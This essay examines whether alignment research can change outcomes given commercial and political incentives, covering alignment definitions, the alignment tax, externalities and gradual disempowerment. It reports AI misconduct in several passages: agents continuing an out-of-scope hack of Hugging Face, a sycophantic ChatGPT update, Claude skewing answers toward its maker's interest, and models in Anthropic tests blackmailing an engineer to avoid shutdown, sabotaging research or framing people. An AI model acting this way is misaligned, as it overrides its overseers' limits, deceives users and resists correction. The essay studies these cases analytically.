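# Whether alignment research can change outcomes when developers, markets and governments have other incentives

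## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to check that they do. How much good it can do depends partly on the science and partly on the organisations that would have to use the results. If somebody published a full solution to alignment tomorrow, would the companies building AI use it?

The main companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese firms also build large models, and some release theirs for anyone to download.

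Some people think alignment research can clearly change outcomes, since no company wants to build something it cannot control. One writer argued in November 2025 that companies would reject a solution to alignment even if someone gave them one. Part of this disagreement is about how companies behave, but much of it comes from people picturing different solutions, because "aligned" has at least three meanings in the debate.

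### What "aligned" can mean

At a minimum, developers should not lose control of an aligned system. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, compared existing definitions and found that some cover failures already happening in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Apollo's own scheme has three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

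Paul Christiano (2018) gave the usual definition of intent alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*: an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motive but not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the person wanted. The definition also doesn't address whether the person *ought* to want it. Christiano, who went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI, concedes that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system.

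A system can fail this test without its developers permanently losing control of it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a recent incident in which OpenAI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, classed this as a misalignment incident. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on the definition used.

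Public-interest alignment, by contrast, requires an AI to act for the good of people at large, including those who neither own it nor pay for it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws nearly the same distinction, between direct and social alignment, and illustrates it with two invented programmers. Ted wants a program that screens résumés without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data, but the program picks up race from names, addresses and schools and reproduces the bias anyway. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. It does exactly what he wanted, and he changes nothing when he finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation.

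Navigation apps show how a technology can remain under control and do what its users intend, yet fail to serve the public interest. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a town of about 9,200 people near the George Washington Bridge, closed its side streets to non-residents during the morning and evening commutes, with fines of up to $200. Apps such as Waze and Apple Maps had been sending bridge traffic through the town, and more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of the three nearby motorway exits, according to KSL's *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets*. Nobody had lost control of the apps, and they gave drivers the quicker route to the bridge they had asked for, but the traffic burdened residents who had not requested those routes.

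Public-interest alignment is also the hardest of these to define. Großmann points out that if any harmful result counts as proof of misalignment, the word can be used to explain every failure and no test could refute it. Suppose an AI in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That might reasonably have looked fine given what people knew then, but someone judging by later consequences could condemn it. Großmann would fix the target in advance and judge the system against it. This seems right, though it leaves open who should fix the target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 paper by a large group of researchers, treats alignment as a relation among the AI, its user, its developer and society, in which a system can favour one party at another's expense. Even "intent" could therefore mean the user's or the developer's, and the two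 do not always want the same thing.

Whether companies would use a published solution depends on what it does. A method for keeping control of AI protects the people who run the company as well as everyone else. A method for making AI follow its user's intentions also makes a better product. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay from the early years of ChatGPT, describes alignment work as often turning into "product development in disguise". A method for making AI serve the public might require the company to turn away paying customers. People who give opposite answers about whether companies would use the solution may each be right about the one they have in mind.

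### Conflict theory and mistake theory

The argument over companies resembles an older one over politics. In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, Scott Alexander (2018) called the two sides of that older argument mistake theory and conflict theory, names that people in AI safety still use. He credits the distinction to an online commenter called no_bear_so_low. Mistake theory is the view that bad outcomes come mainly from error, so outcomes depend on knowledge and argument. Conflict theory is the view that bad outcomes come mainly from parties with opposed interests, so outcomes depend on power.

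Mistake theorists, in Alexander's telling, treat politics as medicine. The state is ill, everyone is a doctor arguing over the diagnosis, and the doctors need better evidence. So mistake theorists want cleverer experts, and politicians who listen to those experts. Conflict theorists treat politics as war, in which debate plays a small part. An employee can "debate" a raise with the boss, but both know they are on opposite sides, and the result will depend mostly on how much power each has. Conflict theorists therefore want unions and protesters, and suspect that the clever expert works for the other side.

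Mistake theory and conflict theory each have an easy and a hard version. In easy mistake theory, stupid people make simple errors, while in the hard version the questions are difficult and the evidence is thin. In easy conflict theory, the problem is cartoon villains, while in the hard version it is a clash between worldviews that an outsider could understand. The hard versions are the ones worth using for AI. Even intelligent, well-meaning developers can be expected to misjudge a system that nobody understands well and to do what their investors want.

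Alexander leaned towards mistake theory, with less confidence than before, and allowed that both could be true in parts. Both can also be true of the same situation. The essay describes a hired expert who answers every proposal to tax the rich to feed the poor with a slide presentation arguing that it would set off the Yellowstone supervolcano. The expert has an interest, but the people who believe the slides are merely mistaken, and argument could persuade them, as a reader points out in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). Another commenter, under the original essay, added that the expert could be paid and still be right about the volcano.

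The two theories also overlap. In a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), Alexander accepted as fair the challenge that mistake theorists like to cite public choice theory, which studies incentives in government, even though that theory assumes conflict between special interests.

The same mixture can occur at an AI company. Its chief executive may own shares whose value depends on a launch and also sincerely believe that the model is safe. Even the executive may not know how much the shares influence the belief. New evidence might change the executive's mind, but it would probably have to be stronger than what would convince someone with nothing at stake.

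### Why a working method might go unused

Even when an alignment method works, using it can make a system more expensive, slower or less capable than an unaligned version. This loss is called the alignment tax. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Christiano popularised the term, according to *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to refuse to align a system. At the other extreme, alignment removes all of the system's performance, and the choice is between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, places the likely tax between these extremes.

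*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post Jan Leike wrote around the start of 2023 while working on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the money and labour that alignment takes, and delay before release. Leike measures lost performance by the extra computing needed to win it back. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post has 40%, which seems to count the first answer as an extra.) The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores. But Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch models.

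Whether a company pays for a precaution depends on who would suffer without it. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, like the traffic in Leonia. Suppose a precaution would cost a company $1 billion and prevent an expected $10 billion of harm, of which 5% would fall on the company itself. The company would spend $1 billion to save itself $500 million, so it declines if it considers only its own finances, although the precaution would leave the world as a whole $9 billion better off. The company has not made an error, so explaining the figures to it again would not help.

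Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax both apply to this example. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, which here means caring about the other $9.5 billion. Researchers can also reduce it. If the precaution cost only $400 million, the same selfish company would take it, so a person can be pessimistic about corporate motives and still have a reason to do technical research.

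Competition has the opposite effect. In a race, each developer gains by arriving before the others, so delay brings an added disadvantage: a rival may use the time to take the customers or the lead. The same method therefore becomes more of a disadvantage to use. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* adds that, before a launch, the danger of a faster rival getting there first feels more vivid than the harm a precaution might prevent.

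A developer that wants to avoid loss of control may still accept a risk of it that the public would refuse. This can happen when the developer would gain most of the reward for winning a race but bear only a small share of the harm from a disaster, with the rest falling on others as an externality.

### From a finding to an outcome

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an action is supposed to lead to a result. For alignment research, there are five steps.

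1. Found: researchers produce a method that works, or solid evidence that a system is dangerous.
2. Believed: the people who decide what to build and release understand the finding and accept it.
3. Adopted: they act on it, even though it costs them something.
4. Kept: they go on acting on it when rivals who skip it start to pull ahead.
5. Sufficient: with the finding in use, the outcome really is better for the people it was meant to protect.

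All five links have to hold for a finding to change outcomes. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, work on a strong link gains little while another link has almost no chance of holding. The links also affect one another. A cheaper method is easier to adopt and to keep using, so what researchers choose to look for can make a large difference to the later links.

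Sufficiency is the link people most easily forget. Christiano does not assume it, and in the talk behind *AI Alignment Landscape* he treats intent alignment as one part of a larger project of "making AI go well". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation running it can still lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals clash with other people's. In the paper's example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" at the company and "quarterly revenue" in the market. Großmann argues more generally that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, because harm can also arise from how many systems interact.

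Traffic again gives a small, measurable example. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers following app recommendations. In heavy traffic, the apps cut carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but as more did, routes converged on the same roads, and in many cases the benefit shrank or reversed. In Rome, emissions under one service rose as much as 9% above their level with no app. A service designed to save fuel showed much the same pattern as the others, so giving each driver a more fuel-efficient route did not reliably lower the city's emissions. These results come from simulations and concern only cars, but the harm in them doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or out of control.

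The three main positions on alignment research differ in which links they doubt. People who think knowledge determines the outcome doubt the "found" and "believed" links. They think the technical problem is hard and leaders may not understand it in time, but that leaders who did understand it would have every reason to act, since a disaster would harm them too.

People who think incentives decide outcomes can grant both of those links and still expect the chain to break at "adopted" or "kept", because a company that accepts the alignment tax alone loses ground to one that doesn't. They also doubt "sufficient", because they expect the parts of alignment that survive this competition to be those that suit the companies and governments using them, which may not be those the public needs.

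Those who think a finding's effect depends on who uses it doubt that the chain is equally strong in every case. The same result might lead a cautious developer to wait and a hurried one to launch. They doubt the "sufficient" link most, because solving the problems that leaders can see may remove their reason for holding back while problems they cannot see remain. A finding could then pass every earlier link and still leave people worse off.

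## The case that incentives decide

The November 2025 argument that companies would turn down a solution to alignment began as a reply to a list of neglected AI safety problems. The list's compiler hoped that company leaders and officials would act better if they understood these problems. The writer who replied no longer believed this, having moved towards conflict theory over the previous couple of years. The writer thought that the people building AI didn't want to build the kind that serves the public, and that even a complete answer to the deepest questions about what is good, and about how to reason about such questions, would make no difference to them.

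The argument has six steps.

1. Companies have to sell their AI products.
2. An AI aligned with the public would refuse some profitable work, such as putting large numbers of people out of jobs or filling the internet with low-quality generated material ("slop").
3. A company whose AI refused this work would lose customers to one whose AI accepted it, so companies build AI that does what the market pays for.
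4. As alignment research advances, companies and governments use only the parts that help them build the AI they want.
5. Companies and governments do not necessarily need most people.
6. So more alignment research does not help most people, and the AI that comes out of it will be bad for them.

Market-aligned AI does what paying customers want, and government-aligned AI does what the government that controls it wants. The argument applies even if both are perfectly obedient and nobody loses control of them. But it depends on the claim that companies and governments can do without most people. If they still needed the public for work, taxes and military service, they would have to treat people tolerably whatever their AI was like.

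### What sells

Jessica Dai defended something close to the first three steps in a 2023 essay on alignment for The Gradient. Dai expected the need for revenue to influence OpenAI's technical decisions however sincere its staff were, because an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members. Dai did not think most people at OpenAI were there to get rich.

Dai pointed to the main training method of the time. A model gave two answers to the same question, and a person (for ChatGPT) or another AI (for Claude) picked the one that seemed more helpful, harmless and honest. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the developers used its predictions to improve the first. Dai compared this to a focus group, and thought it would produce a chatbot that sounds good without necessarily being good. When Dai asked both products to describe a female Asian student whose name began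 with M, ChatGPT named her "Mei Ling" and Claude named her "Mei Chen". Both avoided slurs but repeated a stereotype by making her shy and studious.

That is only one question put to two chatbots. The fact that the alignment methods of 2023 made better products also proves little, since a safety measure can help sell a product and still work, as better brakes do in cars. Dai argues more convincingly that choosing values for a generally useful product is easier than choosing values that would prevent a catastrophe, and that averaging people's opinions is easier than dealing with their disagreements. A company under commercial pressure will tend to do what is easier, especially when it also helps sell the product.

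Commercial pressure can also correct a fault that it caused. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT's default model so flattering that it praised absurd business ideas and encouraged people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Users complained, many publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The pressure worked because the people who noticed the fault were customers. If the flattery had harmed only people who didn't use ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had less reason to act quickly.

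### Would an aligned AI refuse to take people's jobs?

Putting people out of work is the weakest example in the argument. An AI with intent alignment would do it when asked, because it does what its operator wants. Whether an AI with public-interest alignment would refuse depends on whether lost jobs harm the public overall. People disagree about that, as they did in the debate around *In praise of job destruction*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money). One participant expected it to be good even if a vast number of workers quickly lost their jobs, but doubted that this would happen. Another objected that jobs don't only get tasks done, but are also most people's main way to move up in society.

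Suppose a phone company replaces call-centre staff who earn $40 million a year with an AI system that costs $10 million. The company and its customers gain $30 million. The staff find other work that pays them $25 million in total, so they lose $15 million. The public as a whole is $15 million better off, but whether the change is fair may depend on whether somebody compensates the former staff. A government can arrange that through taxes and benefits, but the AI system can't. Its refusal to do the work wouldn't save the jobs either if the company could buy a different system. And an AI that decided for itself which jobs ought to exist would be making a political choice without any authority from voters.

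Korinek and Balwit's polarising recommendation system is a stronger example, since few people would choose it for their society. The second step still holds, because it requires only that some profitable work of this kind exists. But the third depends on how much of it there is. Chatbots already refuse to help people build weapons, and the companies still sell plenty of subscriptions. A company can probably afford to lose 1% of its sales to refusals, but perhaps not half.

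People who hire a worker generally want someone who works for them, and would pass over an applicant who promised to work for humanity as a whole. People buying AI would presumably choose the same way. In 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3.1% of a typical US household's spending, according to government figures, and most of the rest went on the household itself. If aligned AI makes people much richer, they may well spend the new wealth in roughly the same way, and the AI will help them do it. Those who cannot buy or vote, such as farm animals, would then depend on the generosity of those who can.

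However, people's purchases don't reflect everything they want. The same households pay much more in tax than they give away, and many people support a law that makes everyone pay for cleaner air even though they would never pay for it on their own. Spending habits are good evidence that companies will build market-aligned AI if nobody intervenes, but poor evidence that the public would reject a limit that binds every developer at once.

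### Research that helps companies sell

Even if a library held the answer to every alignment problem, companies might borrow only the books on how to make an AI build products without escaping its owner's control, and leave those on how to use AI to become wiser or reduce suffering. Researchers, many of whom the companies employ, might also never write much of the second kind. In that case, the obstacle would be finding the answers rather than getting companies to use them, and paying different people to do different research could help.

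*What just happened?*, a history of the field, claims more harshly that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. Companies ignore the research they dislike, and if this claim is right, the research they like brings powerful AI closer.

In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger described how partial progress on alignment could be dangerous. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while still being untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". On this account, a little alignment research could be worse than none, although enough of it might get developers past this stage.

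The claim that companies and governments will use only the research that suits them is too strong. Companies don't control who reads published work, so a test that reveals deception in a model is useful to a journalist, a court or a regulator even if the model's developer would rather nobody ran it. Some methods also serve several parties. For example, a company that can stop its AI from lying to the company has probably learned something about how to stop it from lying to customers.

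### Who needs most people?

The step about not needing people rests on economics. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as human effort that produces something of value, and capital as things like factories, data centres and software, along with the money that pays for them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The essay's central claim is that AI lets capital substitute for labour in more and more kinds of work, so an employer who once had to pay people for their time can pay for a data centre instead.

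Suppose a human worker costs $6,000 a month and an AI that does the same work costs $1,000. With $12,000 a month, a firm can employ one human and six AIs, while a rival that employs only AIs gets the work of twelve people. Investors will prefer the rival, even if every AI at both firms does exactly what its owner wants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues, applies this reasoning to states and culture as well as the economy. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need people to run. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI did the work and the fighting, those reasons would weaken, even without a sudden takeover. The losses could also reinforce each other,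 since companies can use economic power to influence laws, and those laws can bring them more economic power. The paper concludes that humanity as a whole could permanently lose its influence.

Critics reply that shareholders and voters don't want to lose power either. If alignment works, they can have AI systems represent their interests, and an owner can let an AI run a company while keeping the final say over how to spend the profits. The disagreement is largely about how much harder it is to compete while keeping that final say. One group might tell its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a rival group adds that its human members must stay in charge. If staying in charge slows every decision, the rival keeps falling further behind. If getting alignment right takes only a one-off effort, the rival can then compete nearly as well as the first group.

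The critics have a good case against the paper's conclusion about all of humanity, but a weaker one against the November argument, which concerns *most* people. If a few thousand owners keep control of their AI systems, nearly everyone else has still lost influence.

People could lose influence without becoming poor. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* forecasts that most people will live in material abundance on some kind of basic income, with no say over how anyone uses the rest of the universe. Supporting everyone would cost those in control so little that they would probably do it unless they were sadistic. The low cost is plausible, since feeding eight billion people at a dollar a day each would take about $2.9 trillion a year, which is under 3% of the world's output today and would be a far smaller share of a much larger economy. But people living on such an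 income would depend on the goodwill of those in control, and couldn't do much if that goodwill ended.

Between about 1760 and 1830, English landowners used acts of Parliament to enclose land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common. Farming became more productive, and living standards eventually rose for every class, but many villagers became landless labourers and stayed poor for the rest of their lives. The later improvement also came in an economy whose factory owners needed workers. AI might remove that need, so the improvement is weaker evidence about AI than it first looks.

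The first five steps, if granted, support the conclusion that alignment research alone won't secure a good outcome for most people. They don't support the stronger conclusion that more research fails to help most people, because research that prevents an AI from killing everyone helps everyone, including people who end up with no influence. The writer's remedy, outside pressure to reduce the companies' power, fits the narrower conclusion just as well.

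### A billion dollars against a one-in-a-million chance

These steps explain little about loss of control. Neither customers nor developers want an AI that disobeys them, so market incentives mostly match the public interest here. Explaining why a company might still risk losing control requires the idea of an externality.

Krueger's example in *Sociotechnical AI safety* is a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The talk gives no further figures, but some invented ones show how differently the company and the public should see the gamble. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners and staff number 5,000, and each life is valued at $10 million. If everyone dies, the company loses its $1 trillion and lives worth $50 billion, while the public loses eight billion lives, worth $80 quadrillion.

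| Who is counting | Gain | Loss if everyone dies | Expected loss at one in a million | Risk at which the gamble stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1 billion | $1.05 trillion | About $1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone | $1 billion | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion | 1 in 80 million |

The company's gain is nearly a thousand times its expected loss, but the expected loss to everyone together is eighty times the gain. A company that considers only its own interests will go ahead at any risk between 1 in 80 million and about 1 in 1,000, even though doing so leaves the world worse off.

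The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value of a life. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths, so the gamble is bad for the public unless a life is worth less than $125,000. The table leaves out what customers gain, and some inventions are worth far more to their users than to their makers. If the system were worth another $79 billion to customers, the public would break even. But the table also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and counting them would make the gamble worse.

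Krueger adds that if such systems exist, we are probably all going to die very quickly. That doesn't follow from odds of one in a million per launch, because it would take nearly 700,000 independent launches to bring the chance of disaster to one half. The prediction makes more sense if developers would also accept much worse odds and, judging by the table, a purely selfish company would.

### "They would die too"

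Someone in the November discussion objected that losing control of AI would also kill the people who run the companies. The objector expected the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, to all accept a solution to loss of control if somebody handed them one. Some of them might want AI to make them rulers of the universe, but they would still need it to obey them.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that companies would reject every kind of alignment. It doesn't contradict the original argument, which was about a solution to the problem of what is good. A leader could reject that solution and still gladly adopt a method for staying in control. The reply even gives the pessimist some support, since such a method would serve a would-be emperor as well as anyone else.

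Fear of death also deters leaders from large risks more than from small ones. Suppose a leader who owns a tenth of the company would gain $100 million from Krueger's gamble and values staying alive at $100 billion. A 10% chance of death would cost this leader $10 billion, so the leader refuses. A one-in-a-million chance would cost $100,000, so the leader accepts. The leader would accept any risk below 1 in 1,000, which is about the same threshold as the company's, because the leader counts only their own life and not the other eight billion.

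Real alignment solutions are also likely to be expensive and uncertain, rather than free, finished and known to work. A leader worried enough to slow down for them might face pressure from investors, lose their job or fall behind competitors. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" partly because it suggests that a developer can pay a sum and then have an aligned system. Much of the time and effort goes into finding out whether the system is safe. An organisation takes weeks to discuss results and reach a decision, while an AI left to improve itself might need only milliseconds for each step.

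A leader who wants to survive has to judge whether an alignment method works before knowing for certain, while a product is waiting to launch. If they wrongly believe the problem is solved, they may take a risk they would have refused had they understood it.

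## The case that knowledge decides

If leaders would refuse a dangerous gamble once they understood it, what they know could matter more than what they want. People argue for this view in three ways: nobody gains from human extinction, unreliable AI sells badly, and even developers who want an aligned model don't yet know how to make one. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

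### Nobody gains from extinction

Late in 2023, an alignment researcher argued on LessWrong that almost everything about the future depends on which kind of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) people learn to build first. In the researcher's view, everyone would die, including the builders, if the first one built was unaligned, and everyone would get a utopia if it was aligned. The researcher thought money and rank wouldn't help in either case, because even the head of OpenAI would die with everyone else or get a utopia that wasn't noticeably better than theirs.

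On this view, developers who hurry mean well but wrongly believe that hurrying makes a good outcome more likely, when it makes one less likely. People who want them to slow down may need money or connections to get a meeting, but then they only have to explain the mistake rather than overcome the developers' opposition. This claim is stronger than the claim that leaders would accept a method of controlling AI that required no sacrifice, because slowing down does require one.

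An example with invented numbers shows when knowledge would change a leader's decision. Say a leader values the good outcome at 100, death at 0, and being first to bring about the good outcome at an extra 10. If the leader is careful, the chance of a good outcome is 60%, and the leader's company has a 50% chance of getting there first. Rushing raises the company's chance of being first to 90% but lowers the chance of a good outcome to 50%. Being careful is then worth 63 to the leader (0.6 × 105) and rushing only 54.5 (0.5 × 109), so even a selfish leader who knows the odds should be careful. But a leader who wrongly thinks that rushing lowers the chance of a good outcome by just one percentage point would value rushing at 64.3 (0.59 × 109), and so would rush. Better information would correct that mistake.

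Several commenters on the post thought being first was worth much more than the researcher assumed. One expected the winners to keep competing for status through displays of wealth on a cosmic scale. Another expected that copying a human mind into a computer would be very expensive at first, so the rich would get to do it before anyone else. In the example, rushing becomes rational once being first is worth about 67 instead of 10, which is two-thirds of the value of surviving into a utopia at all. Most people probably don't want to win that badly, but the people who end up running AI companies aren't a random sample and may want it more.

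The researcher replied that an aligned AI would have no reason to favour the rich and would do more good by starting with those in greatest need. That is true of an AI with public-interest alignment, but one with only intent alignment would start with whomever its owner chose. Another commenter argued that governments could agree to ban AGI because they all want to avoid extinction, but they wouldn't agree on a utopia, because one group's utopia would be a nightmare for many others. Governments share an interest in avoiding loss of control, but that doesn't mean they agree on what people should do with an AI they can control.

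The example also assumes that the leader's choice affects the outcome. One commenter compared AI developers to a tourist flying to Bali, who wouldn't sacrifice a hundred million people for a holiday but will still fly if climate change seems likely to be just as bad either way. If each of ten companies thinks the other nine will determine the outcome, all ten may rush even if they understand the danger. The researcher answered that almost nobody would choose disaster if they saw the choice clearly. This is plausible for the head of a leading company, whose decision might matter a great deal, but less so for one of its engineers or investors.

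Some people may also prefer not to know. A commenter argued that many AI researchers choose not to learn about the risk and have motives for that choice. Someone replied that this was still a kind of mistake. Perhaps it is, but evidence doesn't easily correct it. It's also hard for outsiders to tell who is honestly confused, because anyone who profits from a risk can pretend not to see it.

Understanding the danger might not be enough, even for honest and influential leaders. Alignment is an extra requirement, so building an aligned superintelligence can't be easier than building just any superintelligence, and may be much harder. Well-informed leaders might therefore have to wait for years after they become able to build a dangerous one.

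Governments would face this choice without knowing how dangerous that version was. One commenter imagined a 90% chance that an escaped AI would be about twice as effective as the AIs people could still control, which people might survive, and a 10% chance that it would be a thousand times as effective, which they wouldn't. The commenter expected governments to race anyway, and warned that officials who hear how powerful such a system could be may decide they need one immediately. But the commenter also asked whether any real experiment could measure the ratio. If one could, and the ratio was closer to a thousand than to two, racing would look much less attractive. This objection therefore supports the view that knowledge matters, at least while the ratio is unknown.

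Krueger gave a newer version of the shared-interest argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the testimony, available on openparliament.ca, Krueger said that the heads of AI companies are desperate, that they are a few years from building something that scares them, and that they want somebody to defuse the race. Krueger said they are wrong to believe that nobody can, and suggested intervening through the supply of computer chips.

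If Krueger is right, these leaders already understand the danger but lack confidence that anything could stop their rivals. A better alignment method wouldn't give them that confidence, though better ways to track chips might. So knowledge could decide the outcome even if it doesn't come from alignment research. Explanation also may not always be the best remedy for confusion, since, as a commenter on the 2023 post pointed out, it may be easier to stop confused people than to convince them.

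### Unreliable AI sells badly

Another essay from 2023 was addressed to people who mainly wanted to win the race to AGI, whether to make good products or to keep ahead of China. It argued that they should spend much more on alignment, because unsolved alignment problems might be what stopped them from releasing their systems.

The essay predicted that training based on people's judgements would stop working once models became better than the people judging them. If a model proposes a complicated business plan with 100,000 lines of code, nobody can check whether the plan breaks the law, and a sensible company won't let the model carry it out. The essay also predicted that the public would intervene. Americans mostly ignored covid in February 2020 and were in lockdown a few weeks later, and the essay suggested they might react as suddenly to AI. A company whose system had a 10% chance of destroying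 humanity would then be like a drug company asking regulators to approve a medicine with similar odds, and showing that the system was probably safe wouldn't be enough.

This argument relies on customers wanting a product that works and the public wanting protection. Customers are more dependable because they decide every month whether to keep paying, while the public may not react until after a disaster.

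If companies had fully believed the argument in 2023, they would presumably have put more people on the problem. The same author estimated elsewhere that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI had about seven people, less than 2% of its roughly 400 staff, on the team that worked on aligning models too capable for humans to supervise, even though that problem might hold up the company's most important product. The author blamed a shortage of good researchers rather than a lack of interest at OpenAI. That is possible, but companies can often overcome a shortage by paying more or training people.

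Owain Evans, who studies how training in one area changes a model's behaviour in others, makes a more recent version of this argument. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Evans sees the usefulness of today's chatbots as a success for existing alignment methods, but thinks future systems will have to be far more reliable because people will trust them with more important decisions. If so, the commercial reward for alignment should grow as companies try to sell AI for medicine, finance or running other businesses. Customers already punish some failures quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days.

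But customers can only punish a failure that they notice, and they would probably miss one described in Evans's research. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates to those who said they might invest in its maker, Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. A customer who asks once sees a reasonable-looking number. Finding the bias requires asking many times with different company names, which researchers do and investors generally don't. Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs, and much of AI safety seems to be of this kind.

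Rare failures are also hard for customers to notice. If a company gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a day, it will see a fault that appears once in a thousand tasks about ten times a day, and will complain or change supplier. If the fault appears once in 100 million tasks, the company can expect to wait about 27 years to see it. But if a thousand companies of that size use the same agent, the fault will appear somewhere about every ten days. This hardly matters if the fault only spoils a spreadsheet, but if it leads the agent to attack a hospital's computers, it can do serious harm, mostly to people who never bought the product.

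Commercial demand explains why companies want intent alignment in the situations their customers meet every day, but not why they would pay for safety that no customer can observe. Once researchers publish tests that measure a bias, buyers can ask about it, so research can create some of the demand that the argument relies on.

The 2023 essay's prediction that doubts about safety would keep AI off the market hasn't come true so far. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December statement from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Companies still sell these systems. The essay was mainly about models that humans can no longer supervise, so its prediction could still come true for later models.

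### Willing developers don't yet know how

The argument from technical difficulty requires only that a developer can want an aligned model, spend heavily on making one, and still fail. It doesn't depend on selfless leaders or observant customers. Anthropic's research is the best evidence that this kind of failure can happen.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented workplace dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause and tried to fix it. The researchers concluded that it was mainly a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model worked by itself with tools such as email. Where the training didn't apply, the model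 seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including much science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

The researchers then gave versions of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often each version misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

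| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in situations like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting almost exactly the temptation in the tests removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples that also gave the AI's reasons worked much better. The most efficient training looked the least like the tests. It used ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When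 the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Training on advice improved the model's results in broader audits and training on situations like the tests didn't, although the table shows them as the two best methods and makes them look equally good. Anthropic had already released a model trained partly on situations like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Someone who had only the blackmail results could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

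Anthropic wanted to fix the fault and had the money to do it, but its first fix was poor because it didn't yet know a better one. The better fix needed about 1/28 as much training text as the narrow method to reach the same score, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to refuse it. Improvements like this, that take few resources, best support the view that knowledge decides outcomes.

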